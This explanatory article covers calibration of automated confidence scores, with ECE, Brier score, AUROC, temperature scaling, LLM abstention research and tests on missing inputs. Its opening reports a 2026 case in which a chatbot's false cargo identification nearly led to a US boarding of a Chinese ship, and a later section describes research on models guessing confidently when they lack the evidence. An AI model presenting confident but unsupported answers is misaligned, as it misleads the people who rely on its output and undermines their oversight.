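# Confidence scores and verifiable grounds: judging automated systems that sound certain on weak inputs

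## What a confidence score says and what it leaves out

A confidence score is a number or phrase that an automated system attaches to its output to indicate how likely the output is to be right. A face-matching program may return a name with "94%" beside it, and a hospital alarm may put a patient at "high risk" of sepsis. Similar systems screen benefit claims, scan school security footage for guns and help analysts write intelligence reports. The person who has to decide whether to act on the output usually did not build the system, cannot see most of what went into it and has little time to think.

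A system can produce a high score, or a very confident sentence, from inputs that are incomplete, out of date or damaged. Many systems also cannot show what a particular conclusion is based on, so the person making the decision has only the conclusion and the score to go by.

### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the US war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated within the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The report was wrong and nearly led to an armed boarding. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

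ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) gives the fullest sequence of events. An analyst at US Special Operations Command had some intelligence about the ship's manifest, the document that lists a ship's cargo. This intelligence came from a subordinate headquarters in Hawaii, Special Operations Command Pacific. The analyst put it to a chatbot. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and the like) from government databases, and its answer misidentified the cargo as nuclear weapons components. The analyst then used AI a second time, to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.

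Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces long passages of CNN's text, in which two sources say armed personnel then prepared for a boarding. One of them and a third source say military aircraft were in the air. Just before the operation was due to start, officials looked more closely at the report and found that AI had helped to produce it and that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong, so they called off the boarding.

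All of this rests on four unnamed sources who spoke to CNN. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not answer CNN's requests for comment, according to Schuler (2026) in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*. US Central Command, which runs American forces in the region, had no immediate comment either, according to an agency story in The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, so outsiders cannot check the chatbot's answer against the true cargo and have to take the sources' word that the answer was false. The outline seems likely to be right, since several people describe the same aborted operation, but the finer details deserve less trust.

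Some of those details have already changed in the retelling. In The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, a special operations analyst discovers that AI had generated the report. In CNN's original text, the analyst wrote the report and officials discovered that AI had generated it. This small error turns the person who made the mistake into the one who caught it, and a reader would notice only by going back to CNN's text.

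### Three questions about one output

An officer who receives that report and has to recommend for or against a boarding might want to know three things: how often the chatbot is right about this sort of thing, how good its information was this time, and what shows that this ship has nuclear components on board. Each question needs different evidence, and the answer to one can be reassuring even when the answer to another is terrible. They are easy to confuse when someone asks only whether the report is "reliable".

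A system's track record shows how often it has been right, but a high overall rate can hide a very low one on the answers that would lead somebody to send a boarding party. Suppose the chatbot has identified 1,000 cargoes and 990 of its answers were correct, which makes it 99% accurate. If it answered "nuclear weapons components" only ten times, and those were its ten mistakes, then every nuclear alarm it raised was false. An officer who knew only the overall rate would probably still trust the next answer.

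In the real case, the officer would have struggled to find any record. It is unclear whether the analyst used a commercial chatbot or one that the government had built. Knowing which would not have helped much, because a government label does not show how a chatbot performed in tests. A former senior official also told CNN that the government's internal tools are not necessarily very different from the commercial ones.

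A track record describes past inputs, and the present one may be worse. If the chatbot earned its 99% on complete, legible manifests, that figure is not much of a guide to its answer on a garbled one. Information can also exist but never reach the decision. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* concerns a case in which the military missed a note marking one of its targets as a school. A target list may look no different when such a note is missing.

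The intelligence about the Chinese ship's manifest may have been thin or ambiguous, and the chatbot filled a gap with a guess. Or the intelligence may have been good, and the chatbot misread it. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* calls the error a hallucination, meaning output that a language model has made up, and that could well be right. ynet's account is more cautious and reports only an incorrect conclusion drawn from a mixture of sources. The cause matters to anyone trying to prevent a repeat, because better intelligence would not stop a chatbot from inventing things, and even a better chatbot might have guessed wrongly if the intelligence was vague.

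Showing that the conclusion is true takes evidence about the ship, such as a line in the manifest naming a controlled part, an intercepted message about the shipment, or a photograph of the crate. "The chatbot examined several sources" is not evidence of this kind, because it describes what the chatbot did, not what the ship is carrying.

An officer with evidence of that kind can largely stop worrying about the chatbot's track record. If the manifest is genuine and lists the part, it matters little that the chatbot is often wrong about other ships. Even an excellent track record cannot fully replace that evidence, because it makes a claim about this ship more probable but gives a second person nothing to inspect.

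Asking this last question stopped the boarding. Schuler reports that the operation was halted only after officials looked more closely at the intelligence behind the report, which they could have done before anyone prepared to board. The human check caught the error and nobody fired a shot, but it came at the last moment, with aircraft already in the air, and a check that late should not be relied on a second time. The Maritime Executive takes roughly the view that the system worked, calling the incident "merely a misuse of resources", while one of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war". Both descriptions fit the facts. Schuler doesn't explain why officials looked again when they did, and it is not obvious that a standing rule required it.

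Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led some of the Pentagon's early work on AI, told the LA Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, according to The Decoder.

### The basic terms

The three questions call for a small vocabulary. Everyday speech uses several of these words loosely, so it is worth fixing them.

Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose a weather service gives a 70% chance of rain on 100 different days. If it rains on about 70 of them, the service is well calibrated at that level. If it rains on only 50, the service is overconfident. Calibration is a property of many forecasts, so the weather on a single day can't show whether 70% was a good estimate.

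In statistics, discrimination is how well a score separates right outputs from wrong ones, or real events from false alarms. Suppose a town gets rain on three days in ten, and a forecaster announces a 30% chance of rain every morning. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but they are useless for deciding when to carry an umbrella because the number is the same on wet days and dry ones.

A forecaster can also have perfect discrimination but very poor calibration. Suppose a second forecaster says 90% before every wet day and 80% before every dry day. Anyone who notices the pattern can predict the weather without error, but it never rains on the days with an 80% chance. Users need calibration to read the number as a probability, and discrimination to sort urgent cases from the rest. A vendor who advertises one has not shown that the system has the other. Both have standard measures, which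 require a record of how the cases turned out.

A weak input is missing, stale, damaged, ambiguous or unlike the inputs the system was built on. The manifest entry "machine parts", for example, is ambiguous because it could cover a tractor gearbox or a component of a centrifuge for enriching uranium. Whether an input is weak depends on the question. The same entry might be good enough for calculating a port fee.

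Grounds are the evidence for a particular conclusion, in a form that someone other than the system can check. When a school's camera system reports a gun, the frame that triggered the alert is grounds, because a guard can look at it and see whether the object is a gun or an umbrella. A score of 97% on the same alert is not grounds, because it gives the guard nothing to examine. Some kinds of grounds are much easier to check than others.

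Provenance is the record of where an input came from, when it was made and what has happened to it since. Suppose a photograph of a crate appears to prove that a ship is carrying missile parts, and its provenance shows that it was taken two voyages ago. The photograph is genuine, but it doesn't show what the ship is carrying now. Without the date, an honest and careful person could check the photograph and still reach the wrong conclusion.

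### How an output conveys certainty

Schuler mentions no percentage in the account of the ship, so the report seems to have persuaded people by other means. An output can convey certainty through a number, fluent wording or an official format, and these differ a good deal in what they are based on.

A numerical confidence score can be checked against outcomes. If a system assigns 90% confidence to a few hundred outputs and someone records how they turn out, they can count whether about nine in ten were right. Many organisations never do this, and the number then serves no purpose. A phrase with a fixed meaning can be checked in the same way. An agency that defines "likely" as a particular range of probabilities can count how often its "likely" judgements were right.

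Fluent wording does not show that a claim is well supported. A language model can write "The vessel is carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme" just as smoothly from almost no evidence as from good evidence. People often sound hesitant when they are guessing, so readers get used to treating confident wording as a sign of knowledge. Readers who apply that habit to a language model have no error rate to tell them how often its fluent sentences are wrong.

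Military decision-makers are used to treating the standard intelligence report as reliable, ynet explains, and this one looked like all the others. While people wrote such reports by hand, the format was a sign that an analyst had done a certain amount of work, and a busy commander could reasonably rely on it. It stops being a reliable sign when software can produce the format without the work. In this case the second use of AI added no evidence about the cargo and changed only how the finding looked. A chatbot's answer that might have aroused suspicion in a chat window went up the chain of command as an ordinary report. The format also doesn't come with an error rate. Even if an agency had worked out how often its past reports were right, that figure would describe reports that people had researched and written.

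The format may also have hidden the role of AI, since officials had to dig into the report to discover it. Commanders who knew that a chatbot had identified the cargo would have had more reason to ask for the manifest than those who thought they were reading an analyst's own judgement.

It is not known how often such errors happen. CNN's sources said comparable ones had occurred before, according to The Maritime Executive, but a rate can't be calculated without a count of all the reports. The opportunities for error are growing. A Pentagon memo, which The Jerusalem Post quotes from CNN's story, proposes giving leading AI models to three million civilian and military personnel, at every level of classification. The Pentagon's principles require its AI to be traceable and reliable, but CNN found, in Schuler's summary, that different organisations use different systems and safety procedures,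 with no single standard for verifying what the AI produces. For now, much of the checking therefore falls to whoever receives the output.

### The order of the work

That recipient may be a duty officer, a head teacher who has received a gun alert, a doctor, a benefits caseworker or a judge. Each has to decide whether this particular output is good enough to act on, given what happens if it is wrong.

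Before a system goes into use, somebody has to compare its confidence scores with what actually happened, since an untested score is no better than a confident tone. The system also has to be tested on missing, damaged and unfamiliar inputs, because a record built on good data may not hold on bad data. Those results make it possible to say where a track record is enough by itself, as it sometimes has to be, because nobody can investigate every alert by hand. Where it is not enough, the recipient needs grounds for the output and has to check them. Rules are also needed on which scores should set off an alarm, who may act on one, and what the person deciding gets to see. The remaining questions are what someone affected by an output can do when nobody can check it, and what the law requires of those who use such systems.

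## Checking a score against the record of outcomes

A calibration test requires the confidence score for each past output and a record of whether that output was right. Most benchmarks for language models (standard sets of test questions) already supply both. But in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) examined the public reports on nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration figure in any of them, although the reports gave results on dozens of other tests. Anyone who wants to know whether such a model's confidence matches its accuracy will usually have to measure it themselves.

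In real use, it takes longer to find out whether the system was right. A hospital may learn within days whether a patient had sepsis, while a benefits office may wait a year for an appeal to settle whether a claim was honest. Whoever runs the test should write down beforehand what counts as right, since it is easier to mistake a near miss for a correct answer once the results are in. They should also keep the score that the user saw, because a newer version of the software may score the same case differently, and the new score is not evidence about the old version.

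### Drawing the reliability diagram

The tester sorts the outputs by score into groups, usually called bins, such as 0.9 to 1.0 and 0.8 to 0.9. For each bin, they work out the average confidence and the share of outputs that were right. A reliability diagram plots these pairs, with confidence along the bottom and accuracy up the side. If the system is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. A point below the diagonal means overconfidence, and a point above it means underconfidence.

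Suppose a system has produced 1,000 outputs and only ever uses three scores.

| Stated confidence | Outputs | Right | Actual accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 500 | 400 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| 0.75 | 300 | 210 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| 0.55 | 200 | 110 | 0.55 | 0 |

On the diagram, the point for 0.55 is on the diagonal, the point for 0.75 is slightly below it, and the point for 0.95 is well below it. Someone who took 0.95 at face value would expect 25 mistakes among those 500 outputs but would get 100. The largest error is at the highest score, which is a problem because people are most willing to act on high scores without checking.

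### Expected calibration error and the Brier score

Expected calibration error, or ECE, reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, where each bin counts in proportion to the outputs in it:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\right|$$

M is the number of bins, N is the total number of outputs and n_m is the number in bin m. The other two terms are the bin's accuracy and its average stated confidence. In the example, ECE is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.09, so the scores are off by nine percentage points on average. For high-risk uses, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, also give the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin and is 0.15 in the example.

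ECE depends on where the tester draws the edges of the bins. Suppose 92 of 100 outputs with a score of 0.82 are right, and 78 of 100 with a score of 0.88. In a single bin from 0.8 to 0.9, average confidence and accuracy are both 0.85, so the gap is zero. If the tester splits the bin at 0.85, each half has a gap of 0.10. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense complain that researchers rarely justify their choice of bins. The choice may not matter much in practice, though. Kim and Kang (2026) compared two kinds of confidence score in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, and the difference between the two changed by only 0.005 to 0.027 across ways of estimating ECE.

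The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between the stated confidence p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the output was right and 0 if it was wrong:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. At a confidence of 0.95, each right output adds 0.05² = 0.0025 to the total and each wrong one adds 0.95² = 0.9025, so the 400 right and 100 wrong outputs add 91.25. The outputs at 0.75 add 63.75 and those at 0.55 add 49.5. Dividing the total of 204.5 by the 1,000 outputs gives a Brier score of 0.2045.

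Suppose the vendor replaces these scores with 0.72 for every output, because 720 of the 1,000 were right. All the outputs then fall into one bin, whose confidence and accuracy are both 0.72, so the ECE falls to 0. The Brier score also improves, to 0.2016. But the scores are now useless for deciding which outputs to check, because they are all the same.

The original scores were still informative, since outputs at 0.95 were right more often than outputs at 0.55. The vendor could keep that information and remove the overconfidence by relabelling 0.95 as 0.80 and 0.75 as 0.70. The ECE would again be 0, but the Brier score would fall to 0.1925, the best of the three. Unlike ECE, the Brier score distinguishes the relabelled scores from the useless constant because it is a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the true probability.

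Neither number isolates discrimination. The usual measure of it is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right output has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A coin toss gets 0.5, and a score that ranks every right output above every wrong one gets 1. The constant gets 0.5, while the original and relabelled scores both get 0.62. Relabelling improved calibration but didn't make the scores any better at separating right outputs from wrong ones. A buyer should probably ask for ECE, the Brier score and AUROC together, and for the diagram with the number of cases printed beside each point.

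### Temperature scaling

The relabelling above is a simple form of recalibration. Temperature scaling is another, which Guo and colleagues recommended in 2017. They compared LeNet, a small neural network of an older design, with ResNet-110, a much deeper one, on a set of small photographs in 100 categories. The deeper network was more accurate but far more overconfident, with an ECE of 16.53% against 4.85%. They argue that once a large network has learned to classify almost all its training examples correctly, it can still improve its training result by becoming more confident, but its accuracy on new photographs doesn't justify the extra confidence.

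The method works like this:

1. For each possible answer, the network computes a raw number called a logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the total. Logits of 3, 1 and 0 become about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04.
2. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number T, the temperature, before applying softmax. With T = 2, the logits become 1.5, 0.5 and 0, and the probabilities become about 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14. A temperature above 1 lowers the top probability, and one below 1 raises it.
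3. To choose T, the developer takes examples with known answers that the network did not train on. A computer searches for the T that gives the right answers the highest probability overall (strictly, the lowest average of the negative logarithm of that probability).
4. The developer fixes T and measures calibration on a further set of examples.

Temperature scaling cut ResNet-110's ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%, and finding T took a fraction of a second. More elaborate methods often did worse. Matrix scaling, which fits thousands of numbers instead of one, raised the same network's ECE to 25.49% because it had learned the quirks of the small set of examples used for fitting. On a set of news articles where the network was already well calibrated, temperature scaling raised the ECE slightly, from 0.85% to 0.91%.

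Dividing all the logits by the same positive number doesn't change which is largest, so the network gives the same answers and its accuracy stays the same, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) stresses. When there are only two possible answers, the ordering of cases by confidence doesn't change either, so AUROC stays the same.

A single temperature corrects uneven overconfidence only roughly. If the 1,000 outputs above answer yes-or-no questions, the best temperature is close to 2, which turns 0.95 into 0.81, 0.75 into 0.63 and 0.55 into 0.53. The ECE falls from 0.09 to about 0.03. But outputs originally scored 0.75 were right 70% of the time, so the system goes from slightly overconfident about them to slightly underconfident. Correcting each bin separately would avoid this, provided each bin holds enough cases for a steady estimate.

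Guo and colleagues assume that the examples used to fit T resemble the cases the system will meet later. If the inputs change, the old temperature may no longer suit them, which is one reason to test on weak inputs separately. The method also requires the logits, but someone typing questions into a chatbot normally sees only the text.

### Getting confidence out of a language model

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. Three common ways to get a confidence score are to read those probabilities, ask the model how sure it is, or ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. Most published measurements are of models from 2025 and early 2026, many of them small, so a newer model could do better or worse.

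Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. Long answers then score low because of their length, so researchers usually take a per-token average instead. The result measures how likely the model was to produce that wording. A true statement with twenty possible phrasings may get a low score for each one.

The score also depends heavily on the text that comes before the answer. Kim and Kang tested five open models of roughly seven to nine billion parameters on four sets of questions. They kept each answer fixed and changed only the prompt before it when they read off the token probabilities. The average score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the longer prompt that had originally produced the answer. AUROC, which measures how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones, rose from 0.568 to 0.757 with the longer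 prompt. The average ECE did not reflect these changes. It was 0.31 both times, because the scores were mostly too low after the bare question and mostly too high after the longer prompt.

Asking a model to state its confidence is easier and works with any chatbot. In the same experiment, the models' stated confidence had an average ECE of 0.433, worse than the token score, and an AUROC of 0.702. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, changing the prompt changed which method had the lower ECE. This may partly explain why published comparisons of the two methods disagree.

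Small models often state nearly the same high confidence whatever the question. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes models of three to nine billion parameters that state close to the maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. In *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026) plausibly suggest that this happens because a language model has learned how people express confidence, which is different from learning how often they are right. All three work for a company developing a different kind of model, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but the measurements on small models fit it.

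A method that combines the two asks the model whether its answer is true or false and uses the probability of the token "True" as the score. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compares this with the ordinary token score on school science questions. The combined method lowered the ECE from 0.383 to 0.320 for an eight-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and from 0.134 to 0.080 for Microsoft's older Phi-2. The gains are modest, and the DeepSeek model remains badly calibrated.

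A model can give the same answer repeatedly and still be wrong, though agreement seems the most natural of the three because a person who gives the same answer every time usually knows it. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested this with data from 53 people on a graduate computer science course, who put each question to a model 50 times. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent but no less accurate. It reached 80% agreement in 62% of cases, and its majority answer was wrong in 36% of those.

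Fifty answers from one model aren't independent, because whatever misled the model the first time is still there the next time. Shuffling the answer options showed that part of the agreement on GPQA came from a preference for certain positions in the list. Adding a second company's model may help less than hoped. In a smaller check on three Claude models, Ding found the same overconfidence in the more capable ones, and GPT and Claude models picked the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain.

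Ding also compared the methods directly, on 50 GPQA questions with GPT-4.1 mini. The ECE was 0.30 for agreement, 0.32 for stated confidence, 0.39 for the true-or-false question and 0.13 for a combined score. With so few questions, the differences between the three methods could easily be noise, but the combination looks worth trying.

Training can improve calibration. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) presents a training method that cut ECE from 17.62% to 9.67% for a score that combines agreement and stated confidence. On questions unlike those in training, the ECE fell from 30.53% to 18.19%, so the trained model was about as badly calibrated on unfamiliar questions as the untrained model had been on familiar ones.

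An organisation should not treat any of these raw scores as a probability. The scores are more useful for ranking answers, and the organisation can then recalibrate them on its own cases. Kim and Kang's results suggest that it should also record the exact prompt, because a small edit to the instructions may make another recalibration necessary.

### Why models guess when they could abstain

A model that doesn't know the answer could abstain by declining to answer or saying that its evidence is insufficient. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, a team mostly from OpenAI, argue that models rarely do this because the usual tests reward guessing.

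On a typical benchmark, a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing. A model with probability p of being right averages p points by guessing and zero by abstaining, so it scores better by guessing however small p is. Even a random guess at a stranger's birthday has a one in 365 chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave some, but possibly less than for an answer containing factual errors. Developers choose models and training methods partly by these results, so they end up with models that are good at taking this kind of test.

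Their account attributes mistakes both to guessing on exams and to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. This stage produces mistakes on its own because some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model fresh from this stage should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. Later training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know these birthdays, but benchmark scores give developers little reason to teach it that.

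*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and hardly ever abstained. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and gave no answer to the rest. A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made nearly four times as many mistakes. When the instructions set no penalty for wrong answers, GPT-5-mini guessed almost every time and got 21.8% right, slightly more than o4-mini's 20.2%.

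They propose telling the model the scoring rule as part of the question. For a threshold t, the instruction is to answer only if more than t confident, and a wrong answer costs t/(1−t) points. A guess then earns p − (1−p) × t/(1−t) on average, which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 0.5 a mistake costs one point, at 0.75 it costs three and at 0.9 it costs nine. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of two for 0.75, but its own formula gives three, and the 2026 paper uses three.)

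This also tests for overconfidence. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues gave the SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. With penalties of three and nine points for a wrong answer, all four models scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. This means that when instructed to answer only if they were more than 75% confident, they got fewer than 75% of their answers right.

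They then tried a simple remedy in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers conflict. Under ordinary grading, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy dropped from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the remedy. But when the grading deducted one point for each mistake, the model's score rose from 0.43 to 0.52.

The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but these experiments don't establish how much of the overconfidence in today's models comes from benchmarks. Some evidence suggests that later training makes calibration worse. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, and less so afterwards. *Position* (2026) cites similar findings for other models. But the rewards in reinforcement learning can come from human raters, who may prefer confident answers, so benchmarks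 need not be involved.

Rewarding abstention directly seems to work. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes training Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with full credit for either a right answer or an admission of uncertainty. On one set of factual questions, the model then abstained 55.2% of the time, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. A model that never answered would also have earned full credit, so the rule needs something to discourage constant abstention. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) uses smaller rewards for "I don't know", which also reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models.

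*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, a reply from November 2026, challenges the proposed remedy. It points out that a model that abstains more when it sees a penalty may just have become more cautious in general, without following the threshold it was given. In earlier work that the paper reviews, telling models the stakes changed how often they abstained by less than it should have, or not at all. A model trained on four different thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, but it still failed a test that the researchers had set in advance. Applying a threshold to the confidence score afterwards, outside the model, improved results in the earlier work. This is probably the safer choice for an organisation that needs a firm cut-off, so long as it has calibrated the score first.

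*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) accepts most of the argument and notes that the rule is decades old, but recommends publishing the abstention rate and a Brier or similar score next to the main result. Two models with 85% accuracy on the questions they answer are different products if one abstains on 5% of questions and the other on 40%.

Kalai and colleagues concede that real users almost never state a threshold, and that sorting answers into right, wrong and abstained leaves out useful hedges such as "I would guess". They also warn against using calibration error to measure made-up answers, because a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated.

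### How a calibration claim can mislead

A vendor can report a low ECE in good faith and still mislead the buyer. One common cause is a shortage of cases at the top of the scale. Suppose the system has given a score above 0.99 only 20 times and was right every time. That record doesn't confirm the score, because a system that is right 86% of the time would also get 20 in a row right about once in twenty attempts. The top bin also barely affects the ECE because it holds so few outputs, even if those are the outputs that people act on. Guo and colleagues note that a reliability diagram doesn't show how many cases each bin contains, so a point based on 20 cases looks the same as one based on 2,000. The shortage is worse when the event is rare, as with guns in schools.

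Missing outcomes are harder to notice. Organisations mostly learn the truth about the cases they act on. Suppose a benefits office receives 1,000 fraud alerts, all with a score of 0.9, and its investigators pursue the 200 that look most convincing. They confirm 180, or 90%, so the system looks perfectly calibrated. If only half of the other 800 alerts were right, the true figure is 580 in 1,000, or 58%, but the office couldn't learn this from its files. Ding had a milder version of this problem. A program could read a stated confidence from the model's reply for only 39 of the 50 questions, and the results on those 39 overstated how well the method worked.

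Acting on an output can also change the outcome. If a hospital alarm leads a doctor to give antibiotics early, the patient may never develop sepsis, and the hospital will record a false alarm. For the fraud alerts, investigators can address this fairly easily by checking a random sample, including alerts that nobody would otherwise pursue. Withholding treatment to test the sepsis alarm would be unethical, so the hospital may need doctors to judge from the notes whether the alarm was justified at the time.

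Averages can hide a group for whom the score is badly wrong. Suppose a system gives a score of 0.80 to 1,000 claims and is right about 800 of them, so its calibration at that level is perfect. It is right about 680 of the 800 claims filed in English (85%), but only 120 of the 200 filed through a translator (60%). The system is underconfident about the larger group and badly overconfident about the smaller one, and the two errors cancel in the average. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* finds no check for differences between groups in Kalai and colleagues' proposal, and most published ECE figures are likewise a single average. The check is easy and only requires a separate diagram for each group, but small groups soon run short of cases in the top bin.

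## Testing the system on missing, damaged and unfamiliar inputs

Suppose a system gives 1,000 outputs a confidence score of 0.90, and 900 are right. Its calibration at that level looks perfect. A tester then splits the outputs by whether the system had all its inputs.

| Inputs | Outputs | Right | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 900 | 828 | 92% | 90% | −2 points |
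| Incomplete | 100 | 72 | 72% | 90% | 18 points |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% | 90% | 0 |

The system is slightly underconfident when its inputs are complete and badly overconfident when they are incomplete. The two errors cancel exactly in the total, as they did for the claims filed in English and through a translator, so the ECE is zero. The Brier score would be little help in detecting the problem either, since changing the confidence scores for the two groups to 0.92 and 0.72 would lower it only from 0.0900 to 0.0864.

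The 90% accuracy also depends on how many inputs are incomplete. If a hospital's link to its laboratory fails and half of the cases arrive without blood results, overall accuracy drops to 82%. If no results arrive at all, it drops to 72%, but every output still shows a confidence score of 0.90. To find this out before the link fails, testers have to deliberately remove the blood results and see what the system does.

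### Why confidence stays high without the evidence

A classifier picks a label from a fixed list and has to divide 100% of the probability among the labels. If a school's camera system has labels only for guns, umbrellas and phones, it has to label a cordless drill as one of the three. Softmax, the function that turns a network's logits into probabilities, makes this worse because it responds only to the differences between the logits. Logits of 3, 1 and 0 give the top label a probability of about 0.84. So do logits of −5, −7 and −8, although these lower values mean much less support for every label.

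Many models need a value in every field, so other software fills in missing values beforehand, often with an average or a normal value. Suppose a patient's blood result is missing. Among similar patients, 80% have a normal result and a 5% risk of sepsis, and 20% have an abnormal result and a 60% risk. Without the test, the right estimate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 60% = 16%. If the software fills in a normal result, the model gives 5%, the same as for a patient whose blood was tested and found normal.

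Kubillus and Obermeier (2026), in *Missing Something?*, argue that current ways of estimating a model's uncertainty ignore the uncertainty that missing values add. They propose a confidence score that accounts for them. On four datasets, the score was better calibrated than competing methods and remained reliable as the share of missing values varied, with no loss of accuracy.

Training is the other cause, because developers rarely include examples with the evidence taken out. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, work this out for models that answer questions about images. If the question alone often gives the answer away, a model that ignores the image does almost as well in training as one that uses it. They prove that the difference in training loss between the best model of each kind is

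$$I(A;V \mid Q) = H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V)$$

Here H is the average uncertainty about the answer A, first given only the question Q and then given the image V as well. The difference is the information that the image adds, which can be small. Across the ten sets of questions tested, at least one of five models answered correctly without the image 46.1% of the time.

The training data contains no blank or mismatched images, so training never penalizes a model for answering confidently about one. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that, when given such an image, the model answers as if it had the one that usually goes with the question.

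### Removing one input at a time

A tester can measure all this with past cases whose outcomes are known:

1. Run the system on a few hundred cases with complete inputs, and record its accuracy and average confidence.
2. Remove one input from every case and run the system again with everything else unchanged.
3. Put the input back in an older version, such as last week's result, and then in a damaged version, such as a blurred photograph or another patient's scan.
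4. Do the same for each of the other inputs, and for groups of inputs that tend to fail together.
5. For each version, compare the fall in confidence with the fall in accuracy.

The results for a hospital alarm might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Version | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Complete inputs | 92% | 0.90 |
| Heart rate removed | 91% | 0.90 |
| Blood results removed | 72% | 0.89 |
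| Blood results two days old | 78% | 0.90 |
| Another patient's blood results | 64% | 0.90 |

The system's confidence correctly stayed at 0.90 without the heart rate, because the system hardly needs that measurement. Without the blood results, confidence should have dropped by about 20 points, but it dropped by only one. A system whose confidence fell whenever any input was missing would also fail this test, because it would send doctors looking for measurements that make no difference.

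When testers use the same cases each time, only the missing input can explain a change in the results. But cases that arrive incomplete in real life often differ from the rest. For instance, doctors may skip the blood test for patients who look well, and the system may do better on those patients than the experiment predicts. Checking the naturally incomplete cases separately is worthwhile if there are enough of them.

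### Confidence that follows the evidence

*Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (Li, Shung and Stadie, 2026) bases a definition of calibration on this kind of test. It calls the evidence a model has at a given moment its evidence state. A model has evidence-state calibration if its confidence before answering matches its chance of answering correctly, and if any change in the evidence changes both by the same amount.

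Ordinary calibration doesn't guarantee the part about change. For one question with m evidence states, let c be the confidence in each state and p the true chance of success. The average squared error then splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{s}(c_s-p_s)^2 = (\bar c-\bar p)^2 + \frac{1}{2m^2}\sum_{s,t}\big[(c_t-c_s)-(p_t-p_s)\big]^2$$

The bars mark averages over the states. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of success without a document and a 90% chance with it, and states 50% confidence in both cases. Its average confidence equals its average chance of success, so the first part is zero. The second part is 0.16, and it can fall only if the model's confidence changes with whether the document is present.

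SuffiCE trains a model to judge whether it has enough evidence to answer. The researchers show the model the same problem with different pieces of evidence, sample ten answers each time and count how many are right. They then ask the model to choose between answering now and seeking more information, and train the probability of "answer now" to match the success rate.

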